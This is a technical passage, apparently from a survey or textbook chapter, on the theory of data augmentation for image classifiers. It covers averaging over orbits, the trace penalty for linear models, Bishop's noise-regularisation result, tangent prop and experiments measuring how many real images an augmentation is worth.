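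In the first setting, the learner does not need to know which images are copies, but Shao and colleagues show that augmentation is still not optimal. These results compare augmentation with the best possible learner, so augmentation may still be much better than training on the originals alone.

### Crops and blur

Crops and blurs do not form a group, because every member of a group must be reversible. No transformation can restore the part of a photograph that a crop has removed, or reliably recover detail that a blur has destroyed. Orbits under crops and blurs also overlap instead of sorting images into separate families. A close-up of a cat's ear belongs to the orbit of the whole cat photograph, but the reverse is not true. Two unrelated photographs may both produce the same crop of blue sky.

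When the transformations form a group, $\bar h(x)$ is the expected value of $h$ given only the orbit that the image belongs to. This connects augmentation to the Rao–Blackwell theorem, a classical result on improving an estimate by averaging out irrelevant information. When orbits overlap, $\bar h(x)$ can no longer be interpreted as this conditional expectation.

The variance formula still holds for transformations that cannot be undone, as Chen and colleagues point out, because its proof does not use inverses. It also holds for a finite number of copies per image. However, the proof requires transformed images to have the same distribution as the originals, and crops and blur do not meet this requirement exactly. Blur weakens the fine detail in every photograph that has any, so blurred photographs could have the same distribution as the originals only if the originals had no fine detail.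 Random resized crops make objects larger and often leave them incomplete. Realistically, these transformations give only approximate invariance, which brings both a saving in variance and a possible bias. The bound on the change in the mean still applies, since it does not need inverses either.

### Augmentation as averaged features

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, built a theory that does not need a group. They consider a classifier that first turns an image into a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x)$. Training adjusts only $w$. For a smooth convex loss and transformations that change the features only a little, they show that

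$$\bar L(w) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w^\top\psi(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \psi(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\,\phi(Tx)$$

Expanding the loss around the average features $\psi(x_i)$ gives a first-order term proportional to the average deviation of the copies' features from $\psi(x_i)$. This term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. To first order, training on all crops of a photograph is therefore the same as training once on the average of their features.

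The result has an equivalent form in terms of a kernel, a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two images are. A kernel classifier labels a new image by a weighted vote of the training images, with more similar images counting more. Augmentation replaces the original kernel with

$$\bar K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{T,T'}\,K(Tx, T'x')$$

so the similarity of two photographs becomes the average similarity between their copies. Two cats in different positions may have little in common pixel by pixel, but some shifted copies of one will resemble shifted copies of the other.

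Dao and colleagues also show that augmentation can turn a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, into a kernel classifier. They augment the data by applying randomly chosen transformations one after another, occasionally returning to an original training image. The result holds under certain symmetry conditions, in the limit of endless augmentation and many neighbours.

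One test of averaging used a kernel classifier with 10,000 features and rotations of up to 15 degrees in both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised accuracy from 39.4% to 45.3%. Averaging the features directly gave 45.2% and took 124 seconds, compared with 291 for augmentation. On MNIST, both methods raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.6%. For this kind of model, averaging the features gives almost all of the accuracy gain from augmentation.

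In the same study, however, training a LeNet neural network on averaged features from CIFAR-10 gave almost the same model as training without augmentation. Dao and colleagues suggest that the next term in the expansion, a penalty on how much the output varies between copies, has the larger effect when a network learns its own features.

### Averaging outputs instead of losses

Augmentation computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses. Feature averaging, in the sense of Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, runs the network on several copies, averages the results and computes a single loss. If the average covers a whole group, the output is exactly invariant. For a convex loss, and with the averaging done on the final outputs, Jensen's inequality gives

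$$\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_T f(Tx),\, y\big) \le \mathbb{E}_T\,\ell\big(f(Tx),\, y\big)$$

Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network returns 0.6 for a photograph and 1.0 for its mirror image. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. The average of the two outputs is 0.8, and its squared error is 0.04.

Lyle and colleagues also compare PAC-Bayes bounds, which give an upper limit on a network's error. Such a bound depends on the training error and on how far training moves the distribution over networks from one chosen in advance. Augmentation doesn't change this distance, so their bound for augmentation is no tighter than the one for ordinary training. Averaging can reduce this distance but never increase it, because it merges networks that differ only in how they treat transformed copies of the same image.

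In an experiment on household objects recorded as lists of points in space, these bounds ranked three networks correctly but exaggerated the difference between the best two. A fully connected network had a test error of 65% and a bound of 1.75, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. A network invariant to the order of the points had a test error of 24.5% and a bound of 0.533. A partly invariant network had almost the same test error, 24.8%, but a bound of 0.67. Lyle and colleagues note that a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower actual error.

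They rank feature averaging first, augmentation second, and using neither last, but this order does not always hold in training. In their experiments on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, a CNN trained with exact averaging overfitted. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) later found that, at small and medium sample sizes, networks trained on flipped images outperformed networks built to be exactly invariant to flips. Training on random copies must therefore do something besides making the network invariant.

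Averaging is easier to justify after training than during it. Lyle and colleagues recommend training on randomly transformed copies or with approximate averaging, then averaging the trained model's predictions over transformed copies of each input. With a convex loss and exact invariance, this test-time averaging cannot increase the expected loss.

Averaging over transformations also makes up for a limit of augmentation. For a linear model with a strictly convex loss and a group that acts linearly on the input, minimising the augmented risk gives an exactly invariant function, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As training went on, the outputs varied less between rotations of new digits but more between rotations of clothing pictures.

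### Models with more weights than examples

The simplest version of the theory assumes many examples and few weights, so it does not describe modern networks well. Chen and colleagues extend part of it to a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent. They assume that some classifier separates all the classes by a clear margin, even on transformed copies of the examples. Their bound on the error then has one term each for incomplete optimisation, the limited number of examples and the failure of exact invariance.

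Later analyses disagree about how much bias augmentation adds in such models:

- Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, show that augmentation can even increase the uncertainty of an estimate, and that it fails to act as a regulariser in certain high-dimensional problems. The outcome depends on the data, the estimator, the dimension and the numbers of examples and copies.
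- *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds that the bias is controllable when examples far outnumber parameters, but can be substantial when parameters far outnumber examples.
- *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) finds hardly any increase in bias at the strengths practitioners use. The bias rises markedly only when the augmentation is unrealistically strong.

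The 2026 result concerns models that use fixed random features and cannot represent the true function exactly. Such a model is already biased, and augmentation adds little bias by comparison. In the two-pixel example, the ordinary estimate is unbiased, so any bias comes from the flips. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, because a small violation of invariance matters more when the model would otherwise be nearly right.

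### A bound based on information

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the generalisation gap without assuming exact invariance. They define the gap as the expected difference between the loss on new, unaltered images and the training loss on the augmented ones. With $n$ training images and $k$ random transformations, their bound is

$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_T)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{n}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_i(E;W)}{k}}\right]\right)$$

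The constant $R$ reflects the spread of the loss, and is half its range if the loss is bounded. The three terms have the following meanings:

- **Distribution shift.** $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of augmented data, $\mathcal{D}_T$, differs from the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is zero under exact invariance.
- **Dependence on the training set.** $I(S;W)$ is the information that the learned weights $W$ contain about the training set $S$, when the learner uses the orbit-averaged loss.
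- **Sensitivity to the random draws.** $I_i(E;W)$ is the information that the weights contain about the particular transformations $E$, given training image $i$.

Bouyahia and colleagues introduce the group diameter to connect the terms. A random transformation moves each image by some average distance, and the diameter is the largest of these averages over all images. A larger diameter reduces the information that the weights contain about individual examples, but it increases the distribution shift and the sensitivity. The theory uses groups, but they state that the results can be extended to other transformations.

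In tests with CNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the bound rose as the rotations and shifts became stronger, and it closely followed the measured gap. The distribution shift term was the largest part of the bound, while the two information terms stayed relatively stable. The experiments therefore show the predicted drawback of strong augmentation much more clearly than the predicted benefit. A larger gap does not necessarily mean more errors on new images, because strong transformations can make the training images harder to classify than the test images.

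The shift term can be pessimistic. Suppose a program flips each image with probability one half, and the mirrored versions never occur in the real data. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log 2$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $R$ is one half, so the shift term alone is about 0.59. It stays at that value however many examples there are, even if the network classifies every original and mirrored image correctly.

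## The penalty hidden in augmented training

Training a linear model with a squared loss on randomly transformed images has the same effect as training it on the average of each image's transformed versions and adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty depends on the transformation, so working it out shows which solutions each kind of augmentation discourages. For deep networks, a similar result holds approximately when the transformations are small.

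### The exact formula for a linear model

A linear model's outputs are $Wx$, where $x$ is the image written as a column of pixel values and $W$ is a matrix of weights. Let $\mu = \mathbb{E}_T[Tx]$ be the average of all transformed versions of the image, and let $C$ be their covariance matrix:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_T\big[(Tx-\mu)(Tx-\mu)^\top\big]$$

The diagonal of $C$ records how much each pixel varies between versions, and the other entries record which pixels vary together. For an image with target $y$, the expected loss is

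$$\mathbb{E}_T\,\|y - W\,Tx\|^2 = \|y - W\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(W C W^\top)$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write each version as $Tx = \mu + \delta$, where $\delta$ is its deviation from the average. The error is then $(y - W\mu) - W\delta$.
2. Square this and average over $T$. The cross term $-2(y-W\mu)^\top W\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]$ is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero.
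3. The remaining term is $\mathbb{E}\|W\delta\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\,W^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(WCW^\top)$.

The trace is the variance of the model's outputs across the versions of the image. It is zero only if every version gives the same output, so the penalty measures how far the model is from invariance on that image's orbit. Averaging over an orbit also lowers the variance of the training loss, as the previous section explained, and this formula describes its effect on the weights.

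The formula is exact for transformations of any size, whether or not they form a group. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) restates the formula as a well-known result.

### An image with two pixels

Suppose the image is $(1, 0)$, its target is 1, and the program mirrors it to $(0, 1)$ half the time. The average image is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Both pixels have variance $\tfrac14$, and their covariance is $-\tfrac14$ because one rises when the other falls. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the expected loss is

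$$\left(1 - \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{(w_1-w_2)^2}{4}$$

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Loss on the original only | Loss on the average image | Penalty | Augmented loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without augmentation, the loss is $(1-w_1)^2$, so $w_2$ can take any value. The penalty is zero only when the two weights are equal, which makes the model invariant to mirroring. Together, the penalty and the loss on the average image leave $(1, 1)$ as the only solution.

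Unlike mirroring, which makes the weights symmetric, adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel only shrinks them towards zero. The noise leaves the average image unchanged and its covariance matrix is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so the penalty is $\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is weight decay. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the best weights are $(0.8, 0)$, and the model returns 0.8 for the image and 0 for its mirror image.

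### Small noise in a network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result for noise to neural networks. (Tikhonov regularisation means adding a penalty on the size of a function's derivatives.) Take a network with one output $f(x)$ and a target $t$, and add independent noise $\xi_i$ of variance $\eta^2$ to each input. If the noise is small, the output is approximately

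$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}$$

Squaring the error, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to $\eta^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+\xi)-t)^2 \approx (f-t)^2 + \eta^2\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (f-t)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of one half before the second derivative, apparently a slip, which does not affect the conclusion.)

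The first derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. In a linear model these derivatives are the weights, so penalizing their squares is the same as weight decay.

The second derivatives are expensive to compute. Their term can also be negative without limit, so a program that minimised this formula directly could keep lowering the total by making the function more curved. Bishop removes the term as follows:

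1. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the function that minimises the ordinary squared loss returns the average target for each input, $\langle t\,|\,x\rangle$.
2. Adding a penalty of size $\eta^2$ moves the best function by an amount of order $\eta^2$.
3. Averaged over the possible targets for an input, $f - t$ becomes $f - \langle t\,|\,x\rangle$. At the minimum this difference is therefore of order $\eta^2$.
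4. The second-derivative term already has a factor of $\eta^2$, so at the minimum it is of order $\eta^4$, which is small enough to ignore.

Only the squared Jacobian remains in the penalty, even if individual targets are far from the network's output, as long as the errors average out for each input. This argument applies only at the minimum, so noise and a Jacobian penalty can have different effects early in training. It also assumes a large dataset, but people often use augmentation because they have too little data.

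Bishop also treats cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For a classifier that outputs a probability $f$, the penalty divides the squared derivatives of $f$ by $f(1-f)$. This equals $f(1-f)$ times the squared derivatives of the score that the network converts into $f$. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so noise mainly discourages steep changes in the score where the classifier is undecided.

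*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives a similar penalty for noise modelled on the artifacts in brain recordings. Because this noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the penalty is too. The second derivatives drop out if the network is nearly linear in the directions of the noise, or if its prediction for the example is already nearly correct, and neither condition requires unlimited data.

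### Tangent propagation

For a small rotation by an angle $\alpha$, the rotated image is approximately $x + \alpha\tau$. The tangent vector $\tau$ is the rate at which the pixels change as the rotation begins. A program can compute it by rotating the image very slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. If $\alpha$ is random with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $C \approx \sigma^2\tau\tau^\top$. Replacing $W$ with the Jacobian $J$ turns the trace penalty into

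$$\operatorname{tr}(JCJ^\top) \approx \sigma^2\,\|J\tau\|^2$$

The vector $J\tau$ is the rate at which the network's outputs change as the image starts to rotate. Pixel noise penalises sensitivity in every direction, but random rotations penalise it only in the direction of the rotation.

In 1991, Simard and colleagues added $\|J\tau\|^2$ directly to the loss, with an adjustable weight, and called the method tangent prop. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, showed that the same penalty also follows from approximating the augmented loss. One pass through a linearised copy of the network gives $J\tau$ without computing the whole Jacobian. A network with zero derivatives for horizontal and vertical shifts also has a zero derivative for diagonal ones, so a few tangent vectors cover many combinations of transformations.

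Simard and colleagues compared tangent prop with training on distorted copies, using a network with 20 hidden units to learn a function of one variable with three flat regions. Tangent prop reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 for distorted copies. Each of its passes also took less computation, so it was about ten times faster overall. They attribute part of the speed-up to a very large penalty weight. With distorted copies, the only way to strengthen the regularisation is to use larger distortions, which eventually make the labels wrong.

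Computing tangent vectors requires smooth images, since pixel values change abruptly when a sharp edge moves. The chapter *Tangent distance* therefore recommends blurring images first. For handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. A stronger blur could close the lower loop of a 5 and turn it into a 6. A weaker blur shortened the range over which the approximation held.

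### Why the approximation fails for large crops

A random resized crop can change an image far too much for this approximation. Enlarging a crop 1.8 times moves a detail from 50 to 90 pixels from the crop's centre, and everything outside the crop disappears. No multiple of a tangent vector reproduces that change. Adding 40 times the effect of a one-pixel movement produces extremely light and dark pixels along edges but does not move them 40 pixels.

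The Jacobian approximation also requires the network to be nearly linear over the whole range of transformed images. Suppose a network computes $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ in the two-pixel example. It returns 1 for both the image and its mirror image, so it is invariant and its augmented loss is zero. Mirroring swaps the two pixels completely, so the average image $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ resembles neither version. The network returns 0.5 for this average image, which gives a loss of 0.25. The Jacobian penalty there is zero, so the approximation puts the augmented loss at 0.25. Including the second-derivative term changes the total to −0.25, which is impossible for a squared loss.

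Balestriero and colleagues likewise say that their approximation holds mostly for small transformations. It therefore describes noise and slight shifts or rotations much better than crops that may keep only 8% of a photograph.

For squared loss, another version of the formula is exact for any network and any crop. Applying the three steps of the derivation to the network's outputs instead of its inputs gives

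$$\mathbb{E}_T\,\|y - f(Tx)\|^2 = \|y - \mathbb{E}_T f(Tx)\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_T\big(f(Tx)\big)$$

Augmentation always penalises variation in the outputs across crops. Only for small changes can the Jacobian stand in for that variation.

### Average images and the number of copies

For a linear model, the augmented loss depends only on $\mu$ and $C$, and Balestriero and colleagues worked out how to compute both without random sampling. They write a shift, rotation or zoom as a matrix that multiplies the column of pixels, then average over the random settings of the transformation. If $I(u,v)$ is the brightness at position $(u,v)$ and $p$ is the probability density of a horizontal shift $\theta$, the average image is

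$$\mu(u,v) = \int I(u-\theta,\,v)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This is a convolution of the image with $p$, in which each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. For example, if shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixels are equally likely, each pixel becomes the average of itself and the pixels to its left and right. Training a linear model on randomly shifted images therefore amounts to training it on blurred images with a penalty.

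In one picture of a cat, random shifts changed the pixels at the cat's outline much more than those inside it. For images described by 38,988 numbers, Balestriero and colleagues found that even large rotations and shears varied the image in only a few directions. Pixel noise varies it in every direction.

Ordinary training estimates the augmented loss from random copies, and a good estimate can take many of them. Balestriero and colleagues needed between 1,000 and 10,000 randomly shifted copies of one 64-by-64 image for a linear model with random weights. Their summary gives the figure as about 10,000.

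Having many different training images can partly make up for having few augmented copies of each. For a linear model on MNIST with thousands of training images, an accurate estimate still required at least 50 copies of each. With small training sets, even 50-fold augmentation gave worse results than training on the exact expected loss.

A network trained for 300 passes receives 300 versions of each photograph, which is more than 50 but far fewer than 10,000. The figures of 50 and 10,000 come from linear models, so neither is a general threshold for deep networks. The figure for a single image may be too high for a well-trained network. As a model becomes invariant, its loss varies less between copies, so a few copies are enough to estimate the average. Random sampling also adds noise to the gradient, which can itself affect training.

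### How augmentation changes the data's spectrum

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* follows the penalty through to the test error of linear models. Suppose an augmentation leaves the average image unchanged, as pixel noise does. Let $X$ contain one training image per row, let $\theta$ be the weights of a model with one output, and let $C$ now be the average covariance over the $n$ images. Training minimises

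$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + n\,\theta^\top C\,\theta$$

If $C$ is invertible, substituting $\theta = C^{-1/2}\beta$ gives

$$\|XC^{-1/2}\beta - y\|^2 + n\,\|\beta\|^2$$

This penalty is equivalent to weight decay on rescaled data. The rescaling shrinks the data along directions in which augmentation changes the images most and stretches it along directions in which augmentation changes them little. It therefore changes the data's spectrum, the list of variances along the data's main directions.

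For example, a dataset might have two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1. One augmentation adds noise of variance 1 to each feature. Another, random masking, sets each feature to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise, so its average stays the same. With many examples, the learned weight of a feature with variance $v$ is $v/(v+c)$ times its correct weight, where $c$ is the variance that the augmentation adds.

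| Variance of the feature | Weight kept with noise | Weight kept with masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Noise hardly shrinks the dominant feature's weight, while masking shrinks both weights equally, as if the features had the same variance. If most of the useful information lies in the dominant feature, masking discards a helpful difference in variance. In this theory, Cutout has nearly the same effect as masking the same share of pixels at random.

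The analysis identifies several situations in which augmentation can hurt:

- **Many more features than examples.** In regression, where the model predicts a number, the added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. This can happen even when the augmentation matches a true symmetry.
- **Masking the wrong features.** If masking hides informative features more often than uninformative ones, the bound on the bias rises to that of a model that always predicts zero.
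- **A changed average.** Masking without the compensating doubling makes the training images systematically different from the test images.

Classification tolerates bias better than regression does. Halving every weight makes a numerical prediction wrong by half, but it doesn't change the sign of the output, so the predicted class in a two-class problem stays the same.

Even extremely weak augmentation can change the solution. In the two-pixel example, suppose the program mirrors the image with a small probability $q$. The loss is $(1-q)(1-w_1)^2 + q(1-w_2)^2$, which is smallest at $(1, 1)$ for every $q$ above zero, although training would take a long time to get there if $q$ were very small. Without augmentation, many solutions fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights is $(1, 0)$.

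Drawing new copies throughout training also has a different effect from preparing a fixed set in advance. In an experiment with 128 features, test error without augmentation peaked at about 128 examples, where the model could only just fit the data exactly. With $k$ fixed copies of each example, the peak moved to about $128/k$ examples, and with new copies at every step it disappeared.

All these results concern linear models. The researchers suspect that the equalising effect of masking may be specific to linear models with many features.

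### Is augmentation a regulariser like weight decay?

Hernández-García and König call augmentation implicit regularisation and object to grouping it with weight decay as explicit regularisation. They use "explicit" only for methods designed solely to limit a model's effective capacity.

The trace formula makes this boundary hard to draw, because in a linear model with squared loss, pixel noise (an augmentation) has exactly the same effect as weight decay (an explicit regulariser). Hernández-García and König instead conclude from Bishop's result that transformations based on knowledge of images should work better than weight decay. They reason that if weight decay is approximately equivalent to random noise, it amounts to augmentation without any such knowledge. In practice, weight decay discourages large weights in every direction, while mirroring discourages only differences between the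 model's outputs for an image and its reflection.

In their 2018 experiments, they also tested how well each method worked with less data. They trained three types of CNN on random subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, keeping the original weight decay and dropout settings. Light augmentation meant flips and small shifts, and heavier augmentation added rotation, scaling, shear, and changes in contrast and brightness. The table shows how much of their full-data accuracy the networks kept, as an average share.

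| Data used | Augmentation | No weight decay or dropout | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| 50% | Light | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| 50% | Heavier | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| 10% | None | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 10% | Light | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| 10% | Heavier | 68.7% | 61.4% |

With a tenth of the data, light augmentation preserved about nine percentage points more accuracy in networks without weight decay and dropout, but only two points more in networks with them. The results varied widely between networks and datasets, with standard deviations of 4 to 18 points.

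In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, Hernández-García and König (2018) also varied the depth of a 12-layer CNN. Without weight decay and dropout, a 15-layer version was slightly more accurate than the original and a 9-layer version was slightly less accurate. With both regularisers, accuracy dropped sharply at both depths.

These comparisons favour augmentation because the researchers did not retune weight decay or dropout for the smaller datasets or the new depths. They acknowledge that retuning might have helped but would have taken considerable time. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that augmentation settings carry over to new conditions better than weight decay and dropout settings do. Hernández-García and König's explanation is that suitable transformations depend mostly on the type of data. In Chou's 2026 experiments, however,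 the best crop range for a vision transformer also depended on the length of training.

In 2026, Bouyahia and colleagues still described augmentation as implicit regularisation and cited its advantage over weight decay and dropout.

### Explicit invariance penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have returned to adding the penalty directly, as tangent prop did. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) compares augmentation, an invariance penalty and a network with the invariance built in. Deep linear networks have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so they can represent only linear functions. With squared loss, augmentation and built-in invariance led to the same best solution. With a well-chosen weight, the penalty came very close to that solution. Augmentation needed much more computation than building in the invariance, and the penalty needed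 an amount in between.

An explicit penalty can also supplement augmentation. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) splits a network's weights into an equivariant part and a remainder that breaks equivariance, then penalises the remainder. If the remainder is zero, augmented training does not tend to increase it, whereas ordinary training might. The paper proves that training with both augmentation and the penalty converges to an equivariant solution if it starts close enough to one. It also argues that augmentation may allow a weaker penalty.

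A penalty can also apply to a single layer, whereas ordinary augmentation acts on the network only through its final loss. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses such a penalty in vision transformers trained without labels. Making the final output invariant helps the network recognise objects but can suppress information about how the image was transformed. The method therefore encourages equivariance in an intermediate layer, where the patches still have a spatial arrangement, and trains only the final output for invariance.

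## How much real data an augmentation replaces

One way to state the benefit of an augmentation is to count the extra real photographs that would have raised accuracy by the same amount. Jonas Geiping and colleagues named this number the exchange rate and measured it in 2022, in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*

### Measuring the exchange rate

They trained networks without augmentation on sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the accuracies, with constants $a$, $b$ and $c$:

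$$f_{\text{ref}}(n) = a\,n^{-c} + b$$

A second curve of the same form, $f_{\text{aug}}$, describes networks trained with the augmentation. For a training set of $n$ images, the exchange rate is

$$v(n) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big) - n$$

The learning curve for training without augmentation gives the error for each number of real images, and its inverse gives the number of images needed to reach a given error. Suppose the error is $20/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ images, which is 20% for 10,000 images and 10% for 40,000. An augmentation that achieves 10% error with 10,000 images then replaces 30,000 real images.

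The method needs a collection much larger than the training sets under study. Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. After they removed duplicates and all CIFAR-10 images, 193,523 training images remained. They trained a ResNet-18 for 60,000 steps of 128 images each, regardless of the training set's size, and repeated each main experiment at least five times.

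TrivialAugment randomly picks one of 14 common changes of geometry or colour for each image. With 50,000 training images, combining it with flips and crops helped as much as adding about 100,000 more images. No other policy on the main chart had a higher peak benefit, but the benefit also fell fastest as the training set grew. Horizontal flips alone helped less but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. The two-pixel example shows the same pattern, since a slightly false symmetry helps only while data are scarce.

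Neither figure is precise. The largest training set had fewer than 200,000 images, so the 350,000 comes from extending the fitted curves. A second calculation, which interpolates between the measured accuracies, estimates that the TrivialAugment combination is equivalent to about 144,000 extra images at a training set size of 48,000, the most that can be measured with the reference networks. Fitting the curves with other formulas changed some values but not the overall pattern.

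### Consistency and diversity

Two properties of an augmentation explain these differences. Consistency is how closely the altered images resemble the real data, and diversity is how much variety they add. To separate them, Geiping and colleagues replaced each of 48,000 photographs with a fixed number of altered copies. The table shows how many times larger a set of unaltered photographs would have to be to give the same accuracy.

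| Altered copies of each photograph | Flips | Flips and crops | TrivialAugment, flips and crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 3.72 | 2.86 |
| 16 | 1.85 | about 4 | 3.71 |
| New copy on every pass | 1.88 | 3.79 | about 4 |

(Values of about 4 are at the limit of the reference range.)

The first row measures consistency. Flipping half of the photographs barely reduces their value, while one TrivialAugment copy of each is worth only 70% of the originals. The increase in later rows measures diversity. A photograph has only two mirror versions, so the value of flips levels off just below 2, whereas TrivialAugment keeps producing new pictures.

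Unrealistic pictures can be useful additions to real ones even when they are almost useless as replacements. Training only on upside-down photographs was equivalent to training on 0.05 times as many upright ones, or 2,400. Adding an upside-down copy of each upright photograph was equivalent to having 1.30 times as many upright photographs.

A transformation that makes labels wrong reduces the effective amount of training data. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, random horizontal flips made 48,000 images only as useful as about 7,700. Transformations that keep labels correct can also reduce the effective amount of data. In the CINIC-10 experiments, colour jitter multiplied it by 0.93 and blur by 0.76.

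### Corrupted images and other networks

The exchange rate also depends on the test images. Geiping and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. For TrivialAugment with flips and crops, an exchange rate existed only up to about 3,000 training images. Beyond that size, the fitted curve for ordinary training never reached the augmented network's accuracy at any number of clean photographs. Training with blur gave the same result at 48,000 images, although it had lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

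Flips with crops had the opposite result, with a value of 3.79 on clean images and 0.25 on corrupted ones. The 0.25 is probably unstable, because if more clean images hardly improve accuracy on corrupted ones, a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a huge number of images.

The general pattern was similar for the CNNs ResNet, VGG and PyramidNet, and wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from augmentation. A Swin Transformer, a vision transformer with extra spatial structure, gained little, while the less specialised ConvMixer gained a lot. Geiping and colleagues attribute this difference to the networks' inductive biases. The evidence for that is weak, because the Swin network may have been poorly trained. It reached only 78% on CIFAR-10 under their training settings, while ConvMixer reached 95%. ConvMixer's value for the TrivialAugment combination at 48,000 images was also only 2.67,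 compared with about 4 for ResNet-18.

Curves of the same form fitted the results of a ResNet-50 trained on subsets of ImageNet. The reference networks in this test had no larger dataset to draw on, so the test provides less evidence about how many photographs an augmentation replaces.

### Invariance explains only part of the gain

If augmentation helped only by making a network invariant, then a network with the invariance built in should do equally well without it. Geiping and colleagues built flip-invariant versions of ResNet-18 in three ways:

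- **Averaging.** The network uses feature averaging over a picture and its mirror image, during both training and testing.
- **Selection.** A fixed rule chooses one of the two mirror versions before the picture enters the network.
- **Constrained filters.** The filters themselves satisfy the symmetry.

All three did better than an ordinary network trained without augmentation. On small and medium-sized training sets, they did worse than an ordinary network trained with random flips, but they caught up on large sets. Random flips therefore provide some benefit besides invariance, and that benefit matters most when data are scarce.

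In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues used transformations unrelated to the true symmetry of the task. They took one picture from each CIFAR-10 class and made its rotations a new class. No rotation can produce a mirrored or shifted picture, so flips and crops created images that could never occur in the test set. Both still raised accuracy, and crops raised it a great deal. Crops also helped the network classify rotations of CIFAR-10 pictures it had not trained on.

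The copies in this task were impossible images, but their labels were correct because a shifted picture of an aeroplane still clearly comes from the aeroplane picture, not one of the other nine. The experiment shows that label-preserving copies can help even if they are unrealistic, which fits the result for upside-down photographs.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Geiping and colleagues suggest that the additional benefit comes from randomness. Random transformations add to the variation in the gradient from one small batch to the next. Many researchers believe that noisy gradients lead training to flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly raise the loss, and that networks at flat minima generalise better.

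To test the idea, they paused training every ten passes and measured the standard deviation of the gradient across random batches. Gradients were noisier at first without augmentation, but that noise disappeared as the network fitted its training images, whereas with random augmentation it lasted until the end of training. They then measured flatness as the average distance the weights could move in a random direction before the loss on unaltered images reached 1. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

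| Training images | Gradient noise at the end | Flatness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops, new copies each time | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Flips and crops, several new copies in one batch | 15.7 | 11.9 |
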